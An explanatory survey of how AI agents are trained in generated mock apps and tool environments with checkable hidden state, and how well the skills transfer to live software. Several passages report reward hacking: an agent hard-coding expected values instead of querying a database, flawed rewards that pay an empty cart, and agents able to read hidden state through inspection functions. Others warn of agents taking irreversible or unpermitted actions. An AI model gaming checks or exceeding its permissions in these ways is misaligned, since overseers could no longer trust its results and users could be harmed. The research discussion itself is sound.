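# Training AI agents in generated software environments with checkable hidden state, and how well the skills transfer to real applications

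## Hidden state, checkable success and the meaning of a transfer gap

Software-using AI agents are language models, often with vision, that operate programs on a person's behalf. At each step the agent reads a screenshot or a tool's reply and picks an action, such as a tap or a typed string, until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. Live software is slow and awkward to practise on, so developers also train agents in *synthetic environments*, which are software that code or a coding model generates and that a training program can reset and inspect. Many are *mock applications*, working imitations of a shop, an inbox or a delivery service with their own interface, program logic and data. The original, which its owner runs and the public uses, is the *live application*. The open question is how much of what an agent learns in a mock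 application still works in the live one.

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that has to order a beef burger without onions. A mock app for this task might open on a menu with pictures, prices and a cart icon. The agent taps the burger, opens the options, removes the onions and places the order, and a page with a green tick appears. The order also adds a row to the app's database, with "beef burger" as the item, 1 as the quantity, "onion" as the removed ingredient and "placed" as the status. The agent never reads this row, but a short program can confirm the order by looking for a new row with those four values. If the tap on "no onions" failed to register, the green tick would look the same, but the row would not list onion as removed.

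An environment's *hidden state* is the set of variables that determine what is true in it, such as the rows of a database. A *state check* is a program that reads those variables to decide whether the agent has done the task. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes 34 mock Android apps built this way, including imitations of the Chinese food-delivery service Meituan Waimai and the messaging app QQ. Each app stores its carts, orders, messages and favourites in a small SQLite database. In one QQ task, the agent must search for "Project Group" and tap Favorite. The check looks in the table of the user's collections for a row whose target type is "group" and whose target number is 4. The agent can take any route to that result. Before every task the app returns to a fixed snapshot, so leftovers from an earlier attempt cannot satisfy the check.

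### States, observations and rewards

The *state* of an environment is everything that determines what can happen next. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divide the state of a web environment into the current page, the contents of the database, the session variables and the history of actions. The *observation* is the part of the state that the interface shows, in their case the rendered page. An *action* is something the agent can do on that page. The *transition* is the rule that turns the old state and the action into a new state. For example, clicking "Add to cart" inserts a row in the database, while scrolling doesn't change it. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the state check passes at the end and 0 if it fails.

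The standard mathematical form for such a world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as

(S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions; T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; R(s, a) is the expected reward; Ω is the set of observations; and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives o and never s. Its aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

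An agent in this position needs a memory. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If it acts only on its latest view, it makes the same move in every place that looks the same. Similarly, the burger app's menu page can look identical whether or not a burger with onions is already in the cart. The exact solution is a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state, which the agent updates after every step. In the paper's small example, a robot stands on one of four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. It is equally likely to start on any of the other three, and each move has a one-in-ten chance of going the wrong way. After a move east with no goal in sight, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

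A shopping app has far too many states to track this way, so language-model agents use a record of the past instead. The phone agent trained in *PhoneBuddy* (Tang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) receives the current screen and the interaction history. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent screenshots in full and replaces older ones with short placeholders. The POMDP also doesn't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, so opening the cart to look for onions before paying is an ordinary action, and often a good one.

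### Why live applications make poor training grounds

The live application is the most faithful training environment, and Tang and colleagues train agents there, on physical phones. But live services require a login and depend on remote servers, and Wang and colleagues rule out real websites for training because of authentication, rate limits and state that can't be reproduced. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task from the same starting point. On a live account, the first attempt may use up the coupon, add to the order history or change the home page's recommendations, and the account has no reset function.

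Some actions are also irreversible. In one task from *Trace2World* (2026), another system that reconstructs apps from recorded use, the agent finds a hairdresser on Meituan, applies a coupon that lowers the price from 38 to 32 yuan, and selects Alipay as the payment method. The task ends before the agent presses "Confirm transaction". If the agent pressed it while training on the real app, every successful attempt would make a real purchase.

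Training in live apps is also slow and expensive. Cao and colleagues measured 4.81 seconds per interaction in live mini-apps, the small programs that run inside the Chinese super-app WeChat, against 0.42 seconds in their synthetic versions. They estimate that reinforcement learning needs one to ten million steps. At 4.81 seconds each, a million steps in sequence would take about 56 days. Using phones in parallel shortens the wait, but they estimate that one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 12 rollouts each, would cost more than $28,000, nearly all of it for device rental.

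The obstacle that affects training most directly is the lack of access to the true state. The record of whether the restaurant has received the order is on a company's server, and the phone does not expose it. Developers therefore use a *model judge*, a language or vision model that estimates success from screenshots or transcripts. For rollouts on live apps, Tang and colleagues had one model write criteria for each task and a second model grade the rollout against them, counting a success only if every criterion passed. Such judges can overestimate success. When Cao and colleagues ran their starting model on 149 synthetic apps, where both methods were available, the model judge reported success on 63.76% of tasks and the state check on 38.93%. In one ride-hailing task, the judge missed that the agent had chosen the wrong intermediate stops, an error clearly visible in the program's state.

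### Two ways to train

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate recorded rollouts. The training program shows the model an instruction and the screen at some step, then adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded next action more probable. Developers usually want only the attempts that worked, so they use the state check to filter the rollouts. Wang and colleagues, for example, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt their tasks and kept 3,578 successful rollouts. A known weakness of imitation is that demonstrations cover only a small share of the situations an agent can get into, as Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. In their experiments, agents first trained by imitation tended to press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because "Submit" occurs in every demonstration while the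 boxes vary.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The state check or a model judge scores each attempt, and the training program makes actions from higher-scoring attempts more likely, commonly by comparing several attempts at the same task. The agent can thus learn from situations that no demonstrator met, including its own mistakes. But the reward is often sparse. Liu and colleagues give it only at the end of an attempt, +1 for a completed task and −1 for anything else, so a model that never succeeds by chance has no successes to learn from. Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model first, so that it succeeds some of the time, and then apply reinforcement learning, as do Wang and colleagues.

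### Three quantities behind "the gap"

Discussions of transfer often speak of a single gap between simulation and reality. The phrase covers at least three different subtractions. Write real(x) for the success rate of agent x on the real target and syn(x) for its success rate in the synthetic environment. Let *start* be the model before the training in question, *synth* the same model after synthetic training, and *live* the same model after otherwise equal training on the real target. Then:

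- *transfer gain* = real(synth) − real(start)
- *performance drop* = syn(synth) − real(synth)
- *training-source difference* = real(live) − real(synth)

Invented figures for the burger app show how far apart the three can lie.

| Agent | Success in the mock app | Success in the live app |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 20% |
| After synthetic training | 85% | 35% |
| After live training | – | 40% |

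The training raises the number of live orders the agent completes from 20 to 35 in a hundred, a transfer gain of 15 points. The performance drop is 50 points, so someone who saw only the second row might conclude that the training had failed. Live training would have increased the gain by another 5 points, which may or may not be worth its price.

The performance drop equals the difference that existed before training, plus the improvement in the mock app, minus the transfer gain, or 5 + 60 − 15 = 50 here. Training can therefore widen the drop while making the agent better at the real task, because the agent improves more in the mock app. Conversely, an agent that scores 20% in both apps before and after training has no performance drop, even though it has learned nothing.

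Developers can use the transfer gain to judge whether the synthetic training was worth doing at all. They can use the performance drop to judge how well a score in the mock app predicts performance in the real one, though the drop means little unless the tasks in the two apps are comparable. The training-source difference helps them decide whether to pay for live training, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires the live training that developers build mock apps to avoid. It also depends on whether the two kinds of training are matched by number of rollouts or by budget, which are very different comparisons when one kind costs $28,000 a pass.

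Cao and colleagues published figures that allow all three calculations. They trained one vision-language model on 969 tasks and tested it on 149 others in live WeChat mini-apps, where people judged success. The starting model completed 36.91% of the test tasks, the synthetically trained agent 42.28% and the agent trained on live apps 40.94%. The synthetically trained agent passed the state check on 48.99% of the synthetic versions of the same test tasks. The transfer gain is therefore 5.4 points, which the paper's abstract gives as a 14.54% improvement relative to the starting model. The performance drop is 6.7 points, and the training-source difference is −1.3 points, slightly in favour of synthetic training.

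The gain is only eight tasks out of 149, and the difference between the training sources is only two. The two training runs also used different sources of reward, because live training had to rely on a model judge. When the researchers used a model judge in the synthetic environments as well, the lead over live training shrank to one task. The performance drop also depends on how the synthetic tests are scored. If the researchers had used the model judge's score of 71.81%, the drop would have been almost 30 points.

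Tang and colleagues test whether adding mock apps to live training works better than live training alone. Their comparison does not measure any of the three quantities, because both agents practised on live apps.

### Early platforms

Work on browser agents of this kind goes back to *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), whose agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. To make the tasks realistic and repeatable, the researchers had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate on real websites how to answer them, and stored the web traffic so that an approximation of each site could run offline. The project also produced MiniWoB, a benchmark of 80 public tasks on web pages of 160 by 210 pixels.

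In 2018 Liu and colleagues extended the MiniWoB benchmark to MiniWoB++, adding longer tasks, looser wording and layouts that change between attempts. In one new task, the agent had to tick 5 to 12 checkboxes. Agents trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning succeeded on 0% of attempts. Liu and colleagues' method extracted rough patterns of steps from a few demonstrations and let the agent explore only within those patterns, which raised the success rate to 84%.

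*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) generates text adventure games in which hidden state is central. A logic engine lays out rooms, places objects and sets a quest, and a grammar turns the result into prose. The paper treats each game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because the player reads descriptions but can't see the underlying state. The generator has an exact record of that state because it built the world, so it can reward partial progress through a quest as well as completion. It can also reveal hidden facts to the agent, such as that the blue chest is locked and has a red apple inside.

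Research on games showed the value of training agents in large numbers of varied environments. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates at random. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. Agents overfitted badly to the small sets, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. When the training levels always came in the same order, agents became competent at the first several and seemed to be making progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Agents had these problems even though the same program generated the training and test levels. An agent that moves from a mock shop to a live one also has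 to cope with software that someone else wrote.

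## How the environments are generated

People wrote Procgen's games by hand, and those games could then generate endless levels. Shops, inboxes and payroll systems have no common level generator, so developers now have language models write the software itself, along with its data, its tasks and the code that checks them. These environments are of two main kinds. In the first, the agent calls *tools*, which are named functions that return text and are backed by a database. In the second, the agent sees a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard.

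On both routes, ordinary program code determines what an action changes. A language model could instead simulate the environment by generating each reply, which would take far less work to build. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) rejects this approach because the replies can contradict one another from one call to the next.

### Starting from the tools

Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, base their system AgentScaler on the idea that every tool does one of two things to a database. It reads, as when it lists flights, or it writes, as when it books a seat. In their notation,

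API(f, α) ≡ op(f)(α; D), where op(f) is either *read* or *write*,

f is the tool, α stands for the arguments that the agent supplies, and D is the database. The reply to a call is whatever the read or write returns. Developers who have a tool's description and a suitable database can therefore run a version of it without the company that offers the original.

The researchers collected more than 30,000 APIs, the functions through which one program uses another, from two public collections and an in-house one. They then had to work out which functions belong together. AgentScaler converts each tool's list of parameters P into a vector φ(P) and links tools i and j if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction:

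sim(φ(Pᵢ), φ(Pⱼ)) > τ

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and τ is a fixed threshold. Tools that take a hotel number and a date end up near each other. Louvain community detection, a standard clustering algorithm, splits the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. This gave more than 1,000 groups, or domains. Similar parameters are only a rough sign that one tool depends on another, so a language model checks the pairs of tools within each domain and corrects the links.

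For each domain, the researchers generate a database structure from the parameters of all its tools and turn each tool into Python code that reads or writes that database. In some domains, they compared the result with the official code of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found the two highly consistent. But that code was already public, and the comparison is weak evidence of how good the results are in domains that have no public original.

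To create a task, the program fills the database with varied starting data, picks a tool at random from the network and follows the links until it reaches a step limit or a tool with no onward links. At each step it fills in the arguments and makes the call, so the database changes just as it would for an agent. The researchers then turn the sequence of calls into a request for a simulated user to make. Every task therefore comes with a solution that has already been run, and later attempts can be judged against its sequence of calls and the final state of the database.

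The weakness of this method is that the walk has no goal when it begins. Song and colleagues object that tasks inferred from such sequences are often poor, and that the sequence makes a bad answer key because most tasks have several solutions. For example, a walk might book a room for Friday and then move the booking to Saturday. An agent that books Saturday straight away does just as well, but its calls don't match the recorded sequence.

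### Starting from what users want

Agent World Model, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, creates the tasks before the software and uses them as its requirements. Apart from designing the pipeline, people supply only the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 uses these to generate descriptions of 1,000 sites and apps, some real (Gmail, Jira, OpenTable) and some invented (PawSitter Network & Booking Hub).

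The prompt for this step limits scenarios to those whose data can be fake and still be useful. Fake prices, orders and sensor readings meet this requirement, but fake news articles, search rankings and chatbot answers don't, so the prompt rules out news sites and search engines. A mock YouTube could have playlists and comments but no real videos or recommendations. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates and limits the number of scenarios in each category.

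GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each scenario. Each must be specific enough to carry out without further questions, and possible through function calls by a user who has already logged in. The remaining steps build software that can support those tasks:

1. **Database.** The model designs a SQLite schema, the list of tables, columns and the relations between them. If one task is to cancel an order, the schema needs a table of orders with a column for their status.
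2. **Sample data.** The model works through what each task presupposes. A task about updating a product's stock needs a product that has some stock, and a search task needs records that match as well as records that don't.
3. **Tool interface.** The model specifies every tool before it writes any code. In pilot runs, some environments needed more than 3,000 lines, and code written without a specification often had inconsistent interfaces. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside programs.
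4. **Checking code.** For each task, the model writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt and reports the relevant changes.

In this system, the checking code reports evidence, and a model judge uses that report and the transcript to make the final decision. Wang, Xu and colleagues chose this arrangement because generated software sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a rigid check would then give the wrong verdict.

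After each step, the pipeline runs what the model has written. If the code crashes, the pipeline sends the model a summary of the error and lets it try again, up to five times. The database, sample data and tool code each worked on the first try more than 85% of the time. To save money, the researchers let up to 10% of a database's tables or data insertions fail, though the finished server had to start. The average environment has 18.5 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and just under 2,000 lines of code. When the researchers repeated the process with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 99% of the databases, data sets and programs ran. With Qwen3.5, an open model, the figures were between 77% and 97%.

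Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this loop mostly fixes runtime errors and doesn't check whether the program makes sense. For example, a payment tool that runs smoothly but deducts the wrong amount would pass.

### Better tests and better sources

EnvScaler also tests whether the tools behave correctly, not merely whether they run. It starts from two existing collections of tasks and has a model infer what kind of system each task presupposes. Models then write that system as a Python class, in which the attributes hold the state and the methods are the tools. Two other models test the result. One sees the tools and the current state but not the code, and makes some calls that should work and some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the tool's code, its reply and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100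 rounds, EnvScaler discards any environment with a pass rate below 85%. This left 191 environments, with an average of 18.6 tools each. The pass rate still depends on the judgement of a fairly small language model.

EnvScaler also creates tasks differently. A model first generates the starting data and then writes a task to fit it, since an agent can't cancel an order that isn't in the database. The model then breaks the task into a checklist and writes a small state check for each item. These checks don't depend on the route the agent took, so the agent that booked Saturday straight away would get full marks. Unlike AgentScaler's walk, though, this procedure doesn't carry out the task in advance, so it doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

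In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise all three systems for relying on tools, tasks or scenario names collected beforehand. In their system, EnvFactory, a search agent looks for gaps in the existing set of environments and finds API documentation, technical reports and usage examples online to fill them. A coding agent builds the database and tools from this material. A testing agent then writes unit tests and sends back error reports until every test passes or the budget runs out. The researchers built 85 environments and 842 tools this way.

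EnvFactory samples tools from a network, as AgentScaler does, but fixes a flaw in the random walk, which follows a single chain even though a tool may need the results of several earlier ones. EnvFactory separates parameters a user could know, such as a city, from those a user would not, such as a hotel's internal number. If the sampler picks `book_hotel`, it goes back through the network and adds `get_hotel_list`, which supplies that number. It then does the same for anything the added tool needs.

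EnvFactory also rewords the requests, because those that a model writes from a list of tools tend to read like the list. For example, "Get the hotels in Lyon, select the cheapest and book it for 3 June" might become "I need somewhere cheap in Lyon on the third". The rewriting replaces explicit identifiers with references to the context, drops steps that the agent could infer, adds some ambiguity and sometimes adds a related second aim. Agents then attempt each rewritten request several times, and the pipeline keeps the best solution as its reference. In a small comparison, training on the rewritten requests raised benchmark scores by at most one point.

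### Mock applications with a screen

A tool only has to return the right text, but a mock application also needs pages, menus and forms that react as the original's do, and developers have to use them to find out whether they work. CUA-Gym, a system by Wang, Lu and colleagues, divides this work between three agents and has produced 94 web apps, including imitations of Gmail, Slack, Jira and Salesforce. The researchers chose what to imitate using a US database of occupations and data on how often people use different kinds of software. Another 16 environments are desktop programs, such as the LibreOffice spreadsheet.

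A planning agent studies the original app's documentation and screenshots, then writes a design, a data model and a prioritised list of features. A coding agent builds the app from these documents. A testing agent then opens the app in an automated browser, tries every interactive element on the list and compares the result with the plan. It also inspects the code for faults such as buttons that do nothing and changes that the app fails to record in its state. Unrecorded changes matter especially for training, because a state check can't detect them.

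The testing agent grades each fault by severity, and the coding agent fixes the worst first. They repeat this until no faults in the top two grades remain. If an app reaches its round limit first, the researchers leave it out until someone has reviewed it. The median app has about 5,700 lines of code, 14 page routes and five types of data, such as users or messages. Some apps imitate the original's rules as well as its look. In the Jira app, which tracks work on software projects, an issue can change status only along the permitted workflow, and its status determines which column of the board it appears in.

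### One mail app, many inboxes

Every CUA-Gym app has the same functions for handling its state. *Set* loads a starting state, and *set current* changes the current state but not the recorded starting state. An inspection function returns both states and a list of their differences. The list leaves out details such as when the user last viewed an item, so opening a message doesn't count as changing it. *Reset* restores the default data. Each call includes a session number, so many agents can use one copy of the app at once without seeing each other's changes.

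Wang, Lu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a mail app in three states. One has an empty inbox, which might suit a task about writing to a new contact. Another has unanswered threads about a project deadline, which might suit a task about finding who has yet to confirm. The third has a large backlog, which might suit a task about sorting unread mail. The messages, labels and unread counts differ, but the interface and code are identical, so a new task needs a new set of data but no new app. The full dataset has 32,112 tasks for 110 environments, or about 290 for each.

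Injection also works for tasks that involve several programs. In one task, a script loads a workspace into the mock Slack, where a colleague has posted the votes on ten proposed product features. The agent has to find the post, make a five-slide presentation from it and export the slides as a PDF.

Unless the training set-up blocks it, an agent could in principle use these functions to read the hidden state directly. The functions sit at the same web address as the app, and the session number appears in the address the browser opens, so the agent could type the inspection function's address itself.

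### Separating the builder from the checker

A task needs an instruction, a starting state and a state check that agree with one another. CUA-Gym generates the instruction first, from a tree of the application's features, with a note of the files and records that it presupposes. For each instruction, a coordinating agent then starts two virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and two coding agents. The *builder* writes one script that creates the starting state and another that creates the finished state, and runs them on separate machines. The *checker* writes a program that scores any state from 0 to 1. (The paper calls them Generator and Discriminator.)

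In one spreadsheet task, the agent must pad employee numbers to five digits by adding leading zeros with the TEXT function. The builder's first script puts the numbers 42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15 in column A and leaves column B empty. Its second script makes the same sheet but fills column B with `=TEXT(A2,"00000")` and the corresponding formulas for the other four rows. The checker's program gives 0.4 for the right formula in the first cell, 0.3 for the formulas in the four cells below it, and 0.3 if all five formulas refer to the correct rows.

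An agent that wrote all three scripts would know how it had made the finished state. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that its check would then tend to retrace those steps instead of measuring whether the task is done. For example, an agent that had written the formula without spaces might test for that exact string, and a trainee that typed a space after the comma would fail even though its spreadsheet was correct. The separate checker's program removes spaces and ignores capitals before comparing the formulas. A single agent's check could also pass a trainee that hadn't done the task, if it looked only for a by-product of the building script, such as a file with a certain name.

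CUA-Gym therefore bars the checker from the builder's scripts and working folder, and the builder from the checker's program. The checker sees the instruction, general guidance on the application and the states of the two machines. The coordinator accepts a task only if all five of these conditions hold:

- the script for the starting state runs without error;
- the script for the finished state runs without error;
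- the check gives the finished state exactly 1;
- the check gives the starting state exactly 0;
- the check contains none of six forbidden shortcuts, such as marking a condition as met without computing anything or giving points merely because a file exists.

If any condition fails, the checker writes a report, the builder revises its scripts, and the coordinator tests again. After five failed rounds, the coordinator drops the task. The researchers found that most dropped tasks have ambiguous or impossible instructions, which revising the scripts would not fix.

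Passing all five conditions shows that the check works on two states, but a trainee can reach many others. For example, a program that gave full marks to any sheet with something in column B would also distinguish the empty sheet from the finished one. The finished state also does not prove that the task is possible, because a script wrote it directly without going through the interface.

The two scripts can also be consistent with each other but not with the instruction. In one task that the paper prints in full, the agent must create a file called `global_expenses.xlsx`, but the builder's script saves the finished spreadsheet under the task's code number. The check has to give that state full marks, so it must accept the code number as a filename. An agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail unless the check also accepts `global_expenses.xlsx`.

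Two later filters address some of these problems. In the first, models from several families vote on whether each task is clear, consistent and hard to cheat. This removed about 3,100 tasks. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times, and both the state check and a model judge that looks at the final screen score every attempt. If neither ever records a success, the pipeline removes the task as probably unsolvable. If their scores differ too much, it sends the task back to the checker. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks. Together the filters rejected about 12% of the tasks that had passed the five conditions, so agreement between builder and checker was a useful but fallible test.

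### Cost, realism and omissions

| System | Built from | Number of environments | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | More than 30,000 collected APIs | More than 1,000 domains | Walks through a network of tools |
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 1,000 | Ten per scenario, written before the software |
| EnvScaler | Existing collections of tasks | 191 | Starting data generated for each environment |
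| EnvFactory | Online documentation | 85 | Sampled tools, with the requests then reworded |
| CUA-Gym | Documentation and screenshots of known apps | 94 mock web apps and 16 desktop programs | Lists of each application's features |

Tool environments are cheap to build. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that their whole pipeline cost $57.09 per 100 samples, or well under a dollar per environment. Specifying the tools cost the most ($23.74), followed by the sample data ($13.75) and the code ($12.81). A mock web app needs about three times as much code, plus repeated testing in a browser.

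The two approaches differ more during training. In Agent World Model, each attempt needs a small server and its own copy of a database file, and 1,024 attempts ran at a time. In CUA-Gym, each attempt occupies one of 2,000 virtual machines, and the model processes screenshots for up to 100 steps. Neither approach needs the rented phones that make training on live apps expensive.

Both routes give developers nearly complete control over the state, but the resulting environments usually don't change between the agent's actions. In a real inbox, new mail arrives while the user is working. CUA-Gym leaves out real-time notifications, and in Agent World Model the database changes only when the agent calls a tool.

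The methods are realistic in different ways. AgentScaler's tools have the names and parameters of collected APIs, but the researchers inferred the database behind them. In Agent World Model, an environment called Gmail is based on GPT-5's knowledge of Gmail, which may be inaccurate. EnvFactory can correct such inaccuracies where documentation exists, but it will also miss undocumented quirks. None of the three gives the agent practice with a graphical interface, such as finding a button.

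The apps in CUA-Gym follow the layout and navigation of real applications such as Slack. To avoid trademark problems, the public versions have generic names, no logos, newly written text and neutral colours, so an agent trained on them practises with Slack's structure but doesn't see its exact appearance.

CUA-Gym and Agent World Model both assume that the user has already logged in. CUA-Gym also leaves out network delays, rate limits, connections to outside services and rare server failures, and it replaces functions such as payment processing with stand-ins that always respond the same way. Agent World Model has no tasks that span several environments, whereas 38% of CUA-Gym's tasks involve more than one application.

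Agent World Model also leaves out requests an agent should refuse. This fits its method of building each piece of software to make ten given tasks possible. An agent trained there gets little practice with requests the software can't fulfil or the user has no right to make. Wang, Xu and colleagues warn that without training on access control, an over-eager agent could read data without permission or make changes it can't undo.

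## From hidden state to demonstrations and rewards

Developers can read a generated environment's database at any moment, but they still have to turn its contents into a training signal. Supervised fine-tuning needs a verdict on each rollout, and reinforcement learning needs scores that separate better attempts from worse ones. A small mistake in how a check awards points can reward an agent for doing nothing.

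### Forms of state check

The simplest state check is a yes-or-no condition on the final state. Most tasks have several requirements, so the condition usually consists of smaller tests that must all pass. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DAVINCI-TOOL*, write it as a product:

pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Each v is 1 if its requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the result 0. For the burger order, the tests might cover the item, the removed onion and the order's status. If the change a task asks for is already in place at the start, an agent could pass without acting, so the pipeline generates a new task.

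Such a condition covers only the fields its author thought of. Comparing the database before and after an attempt reveals every change. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this in six mock sites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. A program called sqldiff lists each row that differs between the two copies, and a language model judges whether the list matches the change the task called for and nothing else. After the burger order, the list should contain one new order. A duplicate order or an altered delivery address would also appear.

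Some tasks, such as finding out which colleague has yet to confirm a meeting, don't change the database, so its contents don't show whether the agent succeeded. For these tasks, Awadallah and colleagues compute the answer in advance, or write a database query that produces it, and compare the agent's reply with that answer.

An agent rewarded for matching a fixed answer can learn to copy it. *EnvLunch* (2026) trained an agent to write programs that reproduce a known result from a database, and gave it both the result and the database. When the reward depended on a match with one database, the agent stopped querying it and typed the expected values into its code. Its accuracy on 208 held-out tasks fell to 16.8%, below the untrained model's 28.1%. The researchers then ran each program on altered copies of the database and based the reward on the worst match. Copied values no longer worked,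 and accuracy rose to 46.1%.

A check with *weighted sub-goals* gives an agent partial credit for completing part of a task. Cao and colleagues tell their coding model to spread the reward over the critical steps and to give nothing for opening the app. One task is to look up tomorrow's weather in the Chinese city of Lvliang. The specification gives 0 on the home page, 0.3 for entering or selecting the city, 0.6 for opening its page and 1 for reaching tomorrow's forecast. In the app the model wrote, the city's page already showed tomorrow's forecast, so the code gave 1 as soon as the agent opened that page.

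These checks can all wait until the rollout is over. Zhang and colleagues also reward progress after each step. They break a task into conditions φᵢ, each either 0 or 1, with weights wᵢ, and define the progress in state s as

Ψ(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s) / Σ wᵢ

A step from state s to state s′ then earns

r = [task complete in s′] + α(Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)) − γε − η

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The constant α scales the reward for progress, ε is 1 if the environment rejects an invalid change to its data, γ is the penalty for that, and η is a small penalty for every step. Suppose the burger task has three equally weighted conditions: the burger is in the cart, its onions are gone, and the order is placed. Adding the burger earns α/3 for progress and removing it loses α/3, so the agent can't build up points by repeatedly adding and removing it.

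### Demonstrations from checked attempts

For supervised fine-tuning, Awadallah and colleagues train smaller models, versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on successful rollouts from GPT-5.4. A rollout can reach the right final state and still be a poor example, so they add two filters to the correctness check. The first keeps only rollouts that a model judge rates at least 4 for efficiency on a scale of 1 to 5, because a student that imitates redundant clicks will be slow. The second rejects rollouts that took an irreversible step, such as submitting a purchase, without the user's permission. They also stop GPT-5.4 from using complicated web addresses to skip parts of a site, because smaller models have trouble copying this and the resulting demonstrations would contain little practice with the interface.

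Wang, Lu and colleagues keep only CUA-Gym demonstrations that score exactly 1. A rollout that earns partial credit is of little use as a demonstration, because the student would also imitate the mistake that lowered the score.

In environments built by others, Yuan and colleagues create demonstrations by first letting an agent explore, then having a model write a request for something the agent managed to do. The program restores the starting state, and an agent carries out the request using hints from the exploration. If the request was to change something, this second attempt counts only if it reaches the same final state as the exploration did, apart from details irrelevant to the task. The researchers remove the hints before training, so the student has to learn to act without them.

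This, together with tasks from synthetic environments, produced 30,395 checked demonstrations. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on them raised its score on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, from 52.4 to 85.1.

Successful demonstrations don't show a model which of its own decisions lead to failure. Yuan and colleagues therefore reset a synthetic environment to a point partway through a rollout, let the fine-tuned model try different next moves, and check how each attempt ends. They then use direct preference optimisation to make the moves that led to success more probable relative to those that led to failure. This raised the τ²-bench score further, to 88.2.

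### Scoring attempts against one another

Many agent developers now use *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several attempts at the same task. The *advantage* of attempt i is

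Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of the actions in a rollout if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

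Cao and colleagues train with GRPO, and their paper illustrates its rewards with a formula for "order a beef burger without onions":

r = α × [cart has a burger] + (1 − α) × [cart has no onion]

With α = 0.5, each condition is worth half the credit. Suppose four rollouts end with a correct order, a burger with onions, an empty cart, and a cart with onions but no burger. Their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the correct order has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.354, or about +1.41.

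Because the empty cart has no onions, it gets the same reward as the nearly correct order. This matters more when no rollout succeeds. If one rollout ends with an onion-covered burger, one with an empty cart and two with only onions, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces leaving the cart empty as strongly as finding the burger.

The formula also conflicts with Cao and colleagues' own instruction not to reward opening the app, since the agent has half the credit before its first tap. CUA-Gym's rule that the starting state must score exactly 0 would have caught the error. One repair is to give credit for the missing onion only when there is a burger for it to be missing from:

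r = [cart has a burger] × (0.5 + 0.5 × [that burger has no onion])

| Final cart | Published reward | Advantage | Repaired reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger without onions | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Burger with onions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Empty | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Onions without a burger | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

Both formulas check only the cart, so an agent can earn full marks without placing the order. A complete check would also require an order with the status "placed".

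In the basic version of GRPO, every action in a rollout has the same advantage. If the agent opens three irrelevant menus before placing a correct order, training reinforces those taps too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores individual steps, in which an action's advantage depends only on the scores from that step onwards.

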